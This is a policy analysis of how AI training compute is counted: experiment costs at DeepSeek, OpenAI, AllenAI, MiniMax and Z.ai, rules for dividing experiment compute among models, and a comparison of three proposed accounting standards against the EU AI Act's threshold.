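Even a count that includes every teacher model leaves out the experiments a developer runs to work out how to train a model. Most companies publish nothing about them. DeepSeek published a cost for training DeepSeek-V3 and stated that the figure excluded experiments, but many people thought it covered the whole project.

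### What the $5.6 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these costs, assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Lengthening the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The pre-training hours correspond to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI checked the hours, which some readers had doubted, against the model's size and training data and found them "if anything high". The dollar figure is less certain because it uses a typical rental price of $2 an hour, while DeepSeek says it trained the model on its own cluster. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range Denain and Wu use for other companies, the same chip-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

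DeepSeek adds that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model or its training to see what difference that makes. The technical report describes several, including a comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit training, but doesn't give their cost. Some of the research also predates the V3 project, because DeepSeek had already validated V3's attention mechanism and mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek-V2.

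The pre-training run itself seems to have involved little wasted work, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. DeepSeek doesn't say how many smaller runs failed beforehand.

### From $6 million to $1.6 billion

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, TechSpot reported that claims about the model's low training cost had cut Nvidia's market value by a record $600 billion in one day. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* also treated the $6 million as a claim about R1, although DeepSeek had published it for V3. This confusion made little difference, because R1's own training would add only about $0.3 million at the same hourly price. People made a much bigger mistake by treating the cost of the final run as the cost of developing the model.

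Some of the corrections made the opposite mistake. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. TechSpot reported the $1.6 billion as a claim about the company's "true costs", and the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, presented server spending of $1.3 billion as the cost of training the model. But servers last for years, and DeepSeek shared these with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. According to SemiAnalysis, the two companies used them for financial trading and serving users as well as for training and research.

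The estimate is also much less certain than DeepSeek's chip-hour count. SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm, calculated it from the chips it believes DeepSeek has, not from the company's accounts. The three news articles all repeat SemiAnalysis's estimate, so they don't independently support it.

DeepSeek appears to have had plenty of computing capacity for experiments. SemiAnalysis believes the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which could provide 175 million chip-hours in a year. Training V3 took 1.6 per cent of that. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could alone provide 18 million chip-hours a year, more than six times what the training took. These figures don't show how much of the remaining time went to experiments for V3.

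### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

Company budgets give a better idea of how much experiments cost. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending, using reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* about documents OpenAI had shown to investors.

| Use | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development | About $4.5 billion |
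| Serving users | $1.8 billion |
| **Total** | **About $6.8 billion** |

The documents reportedly listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the amount to $2 billion. This brings the total for research and development to $5 billion, of which final runs took about 10 per cent. The assumption has little effect on that share, which would be 12 per cent without the doubling and 8 per cent with a three-year period.

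The cost of the final runs is harder to estimate, because OpenAI doesn't publish it. Epoch AI looked at models released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI assumes its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give $130 million, the highest give $1.2 billion, and the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million.

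The other models cost much less. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $70 million at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

Even if GPT-4.5's final run cost $1.2 billion, that would be only 24 per cent of the $5 billion. The finding that most of the money went elsewhere is therefore robust, although the 10 per cent figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

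The spending totals are also uncertain, because the documents date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last three months of the year, and because Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. As a check, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and reportedly made large losses, which is consistent with compute spending of around $6 billion. The $1.8 billion for serving users probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

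The remaining $4.5 billion includes synthetic data generation, models that OpenAI never released and any training in 2024 for models released after March 2025, as well as experiments. The division may have changed since 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than seven times the estimate for 2024.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu used a similar method for MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai. They estimated the FLOP used in each final run, converted it into dollars and compared the total with the spending reported in each company's listing documents. Final runs accounted for 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending.

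MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the training of all the Hailuo models reduces the share to about 12 per cent, which is too low because the research spending it is compared with still includes Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because the disclosed spending covers only payments to outside companies for compute, and Z.ai also owns some equipment.

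Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies, with large uncertainties for each.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of OpenAI's research and development FLOP and 37 per cent of MiniMax's. OpenAI's final runs would account for half of its FLOP only if experiments ran at about a ninth of the final runs' utilisation.

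Few other companies can be compared. Epoch AI has also broken down Anthropic's spending, but it groups experiments and final runs together as research and development compute.

### AllenAI's records for OLMo

AllenAI, the research institute behind Tülu 405B, measures its experiments directly. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for the institute's early OLMo models. These runs used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million chip-hours, or 41 per cent, and about a third of its electricity.

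Even in these records, the experiments' share of the electricity depends on what counts as a final run. Six of the 13 models the study lists as final runs were internal models that AllenAI never released. If their training is counted as experiments, the share rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for Olmo 3, a later family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

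| Stage | Total chip-hours | Final runs | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68% |
| Mid-training and choosing data | 2.48 million | 0.06 million | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.30 million | 0.02 million | 93% |
| Training on preferences | 0.07 million | 0.002 million | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 0.12 million | 92% |
| **Total** | **8.34 million** | **1.49 million** | **82%** |

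Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. Preference training shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. Development took a larger share of the hours in later stages, but pre-training and mid-training accounted for three quarters of all development hours. For mid-training, AllenAI spent about 39 hours on experiments for every hour of the final runs.

The 2025 study of the earlier OLMo models found that development had half the impact of the final runs, or a third of the combined total. Morrison and colleagues give this share as "∼50%" when they compare it with the 82 per cent, so they understate the rise. They attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

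Low utilisation may matter less here than at OpenAI. Development took 82.2 per cent of the chip-hours and 80.9 per cent of the chips' electricity, so a chip-hour of development used only about 8 per cent less electricity than a chip-hour of final training. But power is a rough guide to FLOP, because chips can draw a lot of power while generating text at low utilisation.

The 8.34 million hours don't include the 4.9 million used to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, which Morrison and colleagues list separately because AllenAI ran that work on a different kind of chip. They estimate that data generation produced slightly more carbon emissions than all the final runs together (675 tonnes versus 647).

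Final runs can also include failures and alternatives. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 980,000 chip-hours, but it should have taken 780,000 at the reported training speed. Crashes and other technical problems probably explain most of the difference.

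For one stage of fine-tuning, the team trained four versions of the model in parallel, each with a different learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each update. Morrison and colleagues list two versions as final runs because the team merged them into the released model. The other two presumably count as development, although all four used about the same compute and the team needed all of them to choose which to merge.

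Smaller projects can keep such records too. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, reports about 34,000 chip-hours for the experiments it describes and estimates 51,000 for the whole project. The difference, about a third of the total, went to preliminary work and failed jobs.

| Developer | Measure | Final runs' share | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, early OLMo models | Chip-hours | 59% | 1.7 |
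| MiniMax | Spending, estimated | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| AllenAI, Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | Spending, estimated | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | Spending, estimated | 9.6% | 10.4 |

An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, based mainly on evidence from GPT-3 and two other models of its generation. The ratio for the early OLMo models is within that range. The other four ratios are higher, though those based on spending would be lower if converted to FLOP.

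Applying the four higher ratios to DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million gives a development cost of roughly $25 million to $58 million. The range is only an illustration, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows its ratio. But it suggests that $6 million was several times too low for the project and $1.6 billion far too high.

### Dividing experiments between two models

Most developers train several models, so adding experiments to one model's total requires a rule for dividing them. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP on experiments and trains two models, with final runs of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the large model and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the small one. The final runs make up a fifth of the lab's compute, a share similar to Olmo 3's.

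| Rule for experiments | Large model | Small model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Divide in proportion to the final runs | 7.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Divide equally | 5.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Charge in full to each model | 9.5 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

The large model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several US policy texts, under every rule. The small model stays below it only if the rule leaves out experiments. Counting a sixteenth of the lab's experiments would put it over the threshold.

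Dividing the experiments' compute in proportion to the final runs multiplies both totals by five. For this lab, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on the total would then have the same effect as a threshold of 2 × 10^25 on the final run alone. But the multiple varies between labs. A competitor that already knew how to train the small model could skip the experiments and report 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the first lab's figure for an identical model.

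Equal division ignores model size. If the lab trained a third model with only 10^22 FLOP, it would be assigned a third of the experiments' compute and have a total of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. The large model's total would fall from 5.5 × 10^26 to 4.2 × 10^26, although nothing about that model had changed.

Attributing all the experiments to each model avoids this problem but counts the same operations more than once, as happens with shared teachers. It also treats every experiment as necessary for both models, even those unrelated to one of them.

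Better records would help only in part. If the lab had logged 10^26 FLOP of experiments that served only the large model and 2 × 10^25 that served only the small one, counting just those would bring the large model's total to 2.5 × 10^26 and the small model's to 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold again. The lab would still need a rule for the other 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which went to experiments that informed both models or neither.

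The period also matters, because the lab may use this year's results in a model it trains next year. If the lab assigns that model a share of this year's experiments, the totals for the first two models fall after the lab has reported them. If it doesn't, the lab can lower a model's total by waiting until the next year to train it.

### Whether experiments belong in a model's total

One reason to leave experiments out is that developers can reuse what they learn. DeepSeek built V3 with the designs it had tested in V2, and AllenAI developed the training method for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Both developers also published their methods, so a competitor could use them to train an equally capable model without repeating the experiments.

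Any rule for dividing this compute among models is also partly arbitrary. In the example, the small model's total is between 2.5 × 10^26 and 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP depending on the rule, and no measurement of the model could show which figure is right. An inefficient lab would have higher totals than an efficient one for the same models, so the count would partly measure how well the lab chose its experiments.

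The main argument for including experiments is that a developer can't know in advance which attempt will succeed. If it needs ten attempts to find a method that works, it has to pay for all ten. The cost of developing a new model, as opposed to copying one, therefore includes the failed runs.

Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on the way to a finished system, because a narrow count encourages companies to move work outside it. A lab could, for instance, describe an expensive run as an experiment. They concede that basic research is hard to classify, since a company's research is never completely separate from its products. They want developers to list each activity and explain how they counted it.

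The case for counting discarded runs is strongest when a developer trains several full versions of a model and keeps the best. Like a teacher model's discarded solutions, the rejected versions should count because choosing among them improved the result. All four of AllenAI's fine-tuning runs should therefore count toward the reasoning model's total. They belong to one model, so their compute doesn't need to be divided among several. Small-scale tests of a general method are different, since the lessons apply to many models and other developers can learn them without using any compute.

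For most other experiments, one company-wide total would be more informative than a share assigned to each model. The lab in the example would report 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the large model, 5 × 10^25 for the small one and 8 × 10^26 for experiments during the year. These figures add up to the lab's total compute, and training an extra model would not lower any of them.

### Experiment compute in forecasts of automated research

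Forecasters who study what happens when AI systems do AI research need a separate figure for experiment compute because it helps them estimate how quickly training methods will improve, and better methods benefit every later model. The compute for a final run helps them estimate how capable the next model will be.

Automating research would add researchers but not chips for their experiments. If each test takes 10^24 FLOP, the lab with 8 × 10^26 FLOP for experiments can run 800 tests. AI systems might give it 8,000 ideas to test. The lab would then have to make each test a tenth as large, test only the most promising tenth of the ideas, or buy more chips. The limit isn't absolute, because AI systems could also choose or design tests better than people do. But the lab's progress would still depend on both the amount of research work and the compute available for testing.

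AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run the AI systems that do the research and 35 per cent for their experiments, which is at least three and a half times as much.

The projected budget is fairly similar to OpenAI's in 2024. Experiments and synthetic data together would take 55 per cent of the company's compute, while research and development other than final runs took about 66 per cent of OpenAI's spending. The categories don't match exactly, since OpenAI's share also includes models it never released. The forecast comes from one group. The best split between experiments and AI researchers would depend on how much better those researchers became at choosing what to test.

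A forecast that tracked only final runs could miss a large change in research compute. If the lab in the example increased its experiments tenfold and trained two models of the same size as before, each model's training compute would stay the same, but the lab's total compute would rise from 10^27 to 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Its methods might also improve much faster.

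## Three proposed accounting standards compared

Two developers could honestly report training compute totals for identical models that differ more than fiftyfold, because there is no agreed standard for whether to count the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and experiments. Financial figures are easier to compare because companies follow shared accounting rules. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called for similar standards for compute, so that outsiders can compare figures from different organisations.

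Three proposals are detailed enough to apply to a real model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in 2024. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote a proposal to help the European Commission apply the EU AI Act, and Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles meant mainly to stop developers from gaming the count.

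### The Frontier Model Forum's exclusions

The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on what models can do. It suggests that, until those exist, compute could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

Most of its recommendations concern what to leave out. Developers would not count recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. They would not count discarded versions of the model either, because information from those versions "is not explicitly included in the final model". They could also ignore minor operations if the omissions change the total by less than 5 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula omits about 7 per cent, nearly all of it from attention, so Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP falls just outside that tolerance.

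The Forum also defines what counts as a single model. If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the training compute of all of them counts toward one total. A chat model and a separate filter that screens its answers remain two models, because they aren't trained together.

Under the Forum's proposal, a developer that makes several variants of one base model would report only the best variant in each six-month period, judged by benchmarks or by its own evaluation. This avoids repeating nearly identical assessments. But the variant with the best overall scores isn't necessarily the most dangerous. A version fine-tuned for breaking into computer systems might do worse on general tests, and the Forum lets the developer decide whether to report such a version separately.

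The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) doesn't settle whether a teacher model's compute counts toward its student's total, since its subject is the level of risk at which developers should examine a model more closely. It contains nothing on synthetic data or distillation, and its reasoning could support either answer. The Forum's reason for leaving out discarded versions doesn't apply to a teacher, because the teacher's output does end up in the student's training. But the teacher and the student never become one model, which suggests that each should have its own total.

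### Erben and colleagues' three rules

Erben and colleagues build on the Forum's brief and add three rules:

1. Count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the released model, and exclude only what doesn't.
2. Estimate the total from both the architecture and the chips, and average the two results.
3. Don't require detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them.

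In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's self-play is included in its total under the same test.

They include computation by default because nobody can predict future training techniques, so a fixed list of what to count would soon be out of date. However, their annex excludes data preparation, the generation of synthetic data, the training of the models that generate it, and failed experiments.

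Erben and colleagues derive their 20 per cent cut-off from averaging two estimates, one from the architecture and one from the chips. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18, which they round up to 20 per cent. They argue that anything smaller is within measurement error. The harmonic mean in their annex would give almost the same cut-off.

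This argument treats an omission as a measurement error, but errors can make a total too high or too low, whereas omissions always lower it. A developer could use almost 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, leave out a fifth and report just under 10^25. Under the Forum's 5 per cent tolerance, a developer could use only about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and still report a total below 10^25.

A small amount of compute can also change a model considerably. One stage of Tülu 405B's post-training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. It raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used an estimated 0.2 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its base model, so it would also fall far below the cut-off. Erben and colleagues recognise the problem and would let regulators ask for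 the compute behind any technique that worries them, but a regulator would first have to know that the developer had used the technique.

### Why a teacher's probabilities count and its text doesn't

Erben and colleagues derive their position on teacher models from the same stage of Tülu's training. They exclude the compute used to produce the graded answers, because other developers could reuse those answers. But AllenAI also ran a frozen earlier version of Tülu on pairs of good and bad answers and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Erben and colleagues count the forward passes that produced these probabilities, because the probabilities are specific to one model and would be of little use in training another.

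By the same reasoning, when a frozen teacher is used for distillation, its forward passes count toward the student's total, but its own training doesn't. If two models train each other, the training and forward passes of both count. This happens in generative adversarial networks, where one model produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

The Tülu case is weak grounds for a conclusion about distillation, because the probabilities recorded for Tülu came from an earlier version of the model itself. An ordinary teacher's probabilities can be used to train any student model that divides text into the same tokens, so they are about as reusable as the teacher's text.

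Their reason for leaving out the teacher's training is stronger, since nobody knows how to convert a student's improvement into a share of the teacher's FLOP. Some datasets also have many teachers. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, used 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed training compute.

Erben and colleagues also argue that, in fairness, a company that generates its own synthetic text should not have a higher compute total than one that buys the same data. Their rule achieves this by counting neither company's generation compute, although the EU AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Counting it for both would be just as fair, but the buyer would need figures from the seller.

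### Casper and colleagues' wider count

Casper and colleagues start from the risk that developers will shift compute to activities the rules don't count. Their main example is the distillation loophole, which lets a developer report the compute used to train a small student model but not the compute used to train its large teacher. They would close it by adding the compute used to train the teacher and generate its text to the student's total.

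They exempt models and datasets that are open and free, so small developers don't have to research the history of everything they download. The exemption works if the aim is to count what each developer added to resources anyone could use, but not if a regulator wants to know where a model's abilities came from.

As with public datasets, a developer could exploit an unlimited exemption by publishing its own teacher model. Casper and colleagues therefore add a six-month exception, which slows this tactic by a length of time that matters to a company racing its competitors.

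Casper and colleagues would also have developers report an itemised list instead of a single number. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the list would have three main entries: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training, 8.1 × 10^23 for generating the text, and 3.8 × 10^25 for training the teacher. Readers who disagreed with them about what to count could then work out the total under their own rule.

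Finally, they call for separate thresholds for cost and compute, since each can miss something the other captures. Money spent on human experts who write training examples appears only in the cost. A company that gets its chips at unusually low prices may have a low cost and a high FLOP count.

Erben and colleagues see little advantage in cost thresholds. The price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum would buy about two and a half times as much compute after three years, and a regulator would have to keep adjusting the limit. There is also no agreement on which costs to include. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, but the figure is $14 million if one assumes 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Still, cost may be the only figure anyone can check when a developer buys synthetic text through an API, because the developer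 knows exactly what it paid but can only guess at the FLOP.

### Whether safety work should be exempt

Casper and colleagues would exclude compute used to make a model safer. If that compute counted, a developer close to a threshold could get under it by doing less safety training, and of two otherwise identical models, the one with more safety training would have the higher total.

Erben and colleagues warn against any such exemption. They argue that it is often hard to tell a safety technique from one that makes a model more capable, and that many techniques improve both safety and capability. Training on human preferences, for example, can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and also to follow ordinary instructions better.

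The incentive to cut safety training, which worries Casper and colleagues, has probably been weak so far. DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training took about 0.2 per cent of its chip-hours, and safety training can only have been part of that, so cutting it would have barely changed the total. The risk that developers would abuse an exemption for safety work grows as they use more compute for reinforcement learning. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a quarter of that went to reinforcement learning, labelling the whole stage as safety work would reduce the total to 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold.

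Much safety work needs no exemption. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the model only runs forward passes and its parameters don't change. Under the two questions proposed by Erben and colleagues, this testing counts only if the developer trains on the results. A rule that excludes testing but includes all training would protect most safety work without requiring anyone to judge what a training run was for. Developers could list safety training separately so that a regulator could see how much compute it added.

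### The same model under each standard

The table sets out the main differences. Where the Forum's brief has no rule, the entry is "No rule".

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the released model | Count | Count | Count |
| Attempts a model makes during its own reinforcement learning | No rule | Count | Count |
| Generating reusable synthetic text | No rule | Leave out | Count |
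| Teacher's forward passes in distillation | No rule | Count | Count |
| Teacher's training | No rule | Leave out | Count, unless the teacher is open |
| Discarded versions and experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Count, though basic research is hard to classify |
| Safety training | No exemption | Count | Leave out |
| What the developer reports | One total, for the best variant | One total, averaged from two estimates | Itemised list, with cost and compute |

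Casper and colleagues have the widest definition in most rows of the table. The table leaves out one case in which the Forum's definition is wider than that of Erben and colleagues. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, joins them into a mixture-of-experts model and trains the result a little further. The Forum would count all ten, for a total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, for a total of about 10^25. They accept that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so. If the developer instead merged the ten models by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues would count all the separate training, for a total of 10^26.

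The next table applies the standards to the 8-billion-parameter student in two cases. In the first, a teacher writes a trillion tokens of the student's training text, and the developer keeps all of them. In the second, a teacher supplies probabilities for all 15 trillion training tokens.

| Standard | Teacher writes text | Teacher supplies probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, if the teacher is a separate model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
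| Erben and colleagues | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, open teacher exempt | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, no exemption | 4.0 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |

If the teacher writes text, the student exceeds the EU threshold only when its total includes the teacher's training. The highest total in that column is 55 times the lowest, and would be higher still if it included the experiments that Casper and colleagues also want to count. If the teacher supplies probabilities, the student exceeds the threshold under every standard except the Forum's.

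The rules proposed by Erben and colleagues therefore give developers a strong reason to use a teacher's text instead of its probabilities. The rules also conflict with one of the study's suggestions for catching false reports, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A student that had learned from a large teacher's text would look suspicious even if its developer had followed the rules.

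### Adding a standard allowance instead

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests a way to account for a teacher model without knowing its training compute. Regulators would estimate how much compute the student saved by learning from the teacher and add that amount to the student's total. The adjusted total is an estimate of the compute that ordinary training would have needed to produce an equally good student.

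One proposed standard would adjust for a compute saving of up to about tenfold from using a teacher. Multiplying the student's total by ten would raise it from 7.2 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold. The regulator would need to know only that the student had a teacher, which makes the method practical for closed models and for datasets with many sources.

The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. Several of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples compare the sizes of teachers and students. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, but that doesn't show how much compute a model of TinyBERT's size would have needed to perform as well without BERT. They also include a direct comparison, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. That is a factor of 2.5, which would give the student a total of 1.8 × 10^24.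 They acknowledge that they had to rely on experiments designed for other purposes.

They would count fine-tuning compute only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used for the original training. This threshold comes from a scaling law for pre-training, which predicts that a model needs about 14.4 per cent more compute to reduce its prediction error by 2 per cent, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. The threshold is close to the 20 per cent cut-off in the study by Erben and colleagues, but it assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much as the same amount of extra pre-training. Reasoning models such as R1-Zero have undermined that assumption by showing that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can improve a model much more.

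### Hooker's objections to measuring by compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that better accounting can't fix compute thresholds, because the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. She also argues that existing policies defined FLOP so poorly that developers could easily manipulate the count. Hooker led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere at the time. Erben and colleagues reply to her directly, with mixed success.

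#### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's evidence that the link is uncertain is mostly examples of small models outperforming bigger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

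These comparisons use model size rather than compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses more compute than a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion. The leaderboard scores show that models of a given size keep improving. Better training methods surely explain part of the gain, but longer training may also contribute.

Erben and colleagues accept that small models will keep improving, but reply that a threshold should only pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and that the EU AI Act lets regulators designate a smaller model separately if it proves dangerous. This is a good answer for models trained from scratch, because those at the frontier still use the most compute. It works less well for a student model trained with a powerful teacher, because the student could be among the most capable models and still have a low training compute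 total.

#### Synthetic data and computation after training

Hooker's strongest objection about measurement is that some techniques improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. Her examples include learning from a teacher model's synthetic data, generating many answers and choosing the best, reasoning step by step, and looking up documents. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions usually lets a developer use about 100 times less in training.

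Erben and colleagues count such techniques when a developer uses them within training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero's searches. They exclude later use by customers because they consider it outside the scope of a threshold aimed at model developers. That exclusion is reasonable for a measure of training, but their rules also fail to account for synthetic data, since they leave out the compute that generated it. Casper and colleagues' standard counts that compute, but requires records that many developers don't have.

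Data quality raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues say that regulators can adjust the threshold as better data reduces the compute needed for a given ability. This helps when all developers' data improves together, but it can't distinguish between two models released in the same month with the same FLOP count, even if one was trained on much better data.

#### Experts, ensembles and systems

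Some of the ambiguities Hooker points out have clear answers. She asks whether a count for a mixture-of-experts model should cover every expert or only those active when the model runs, and recommends counting all the FLOP. Multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens already does this. Each token passes through only a few experts, but different tokens use different ones, so the total covers the training of all of them. The count is unclear only when a developer trains the experts separately and joins them later, a case where the Forum and Erben and colleagues differ by a factor of ten.

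Counting all operations equally, as both Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum recommend, is a better answer to her question about number formats than the one Erben and colleagues give in their reply. They say that a hardware-based estimate stays consistent whatever format a developer uses, but such an estimate is only right if it uses the chip's peak speed for that format.

Hooker also objects that products often combine several models. An ensemble, which pools the outputs of separately trained models, can outperform any of its members, and models that use tools or work with other models can do more than a model working alone. The Forum would still count each separately trained model on its own, and so would Erben and colleagues, who argue that an ensemble mostly makes better use of abilities its members already have. That argument seems less convincing for a model that gains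 access to tools. Adding up the members' compute wouldn't solve the problem. Ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each are unlikely to match one trained with 10^25, and access to a search engine adds no training compute. Hooker is right that FLOP can't measure what a whole system can do, and none of the three standards uses it for that.

Her point about a model's history is harder to answer. Developers often release a model after one stage of training, and others then train it further. Some projects spread training across computers owned by many people. Itemised reports would help when the developers are known, since each could add an entry to the previous developer's list. If some participants kept no records, neither method for estimating compute would recover the missing part.

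#### Fixed thresholds

Hooker notes that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choice, and they recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many models. If the threshold is meant to limit how many models are covered, the right number depends on how many a regulator has the staff to assess.

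It would also go out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Hooker would replace a fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, makes similar recommendations and calls for clearer rules on measuring FLOP, which the three standards are meant to provide.

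Nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, and Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to do badly on a test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive for startups, whereas a slowly rising compute threshold would exempt them without testing. This is an argument for using compute to decide which models to test first, and Hooker's objections don't refute it.

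Erben and colleagues also consider a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered. They warn that leading companies might time or shape their disclosures to influence such a threshold. Without a common standard, a company could do this by changing what it counts. If the developer of the largest model doubled its reported total by including a teacher model's training, the threshold would double for every other company.

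## The EU AI Act: synthetic data counts, the teacher's training does not

Unlike the three proposed standards, the EU AI Act has the force of law. Article 51(2) sets its threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but doesn't define what to add up. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the total includes computation for any activity meant to make the model more capable before deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't create an obligation by itself.

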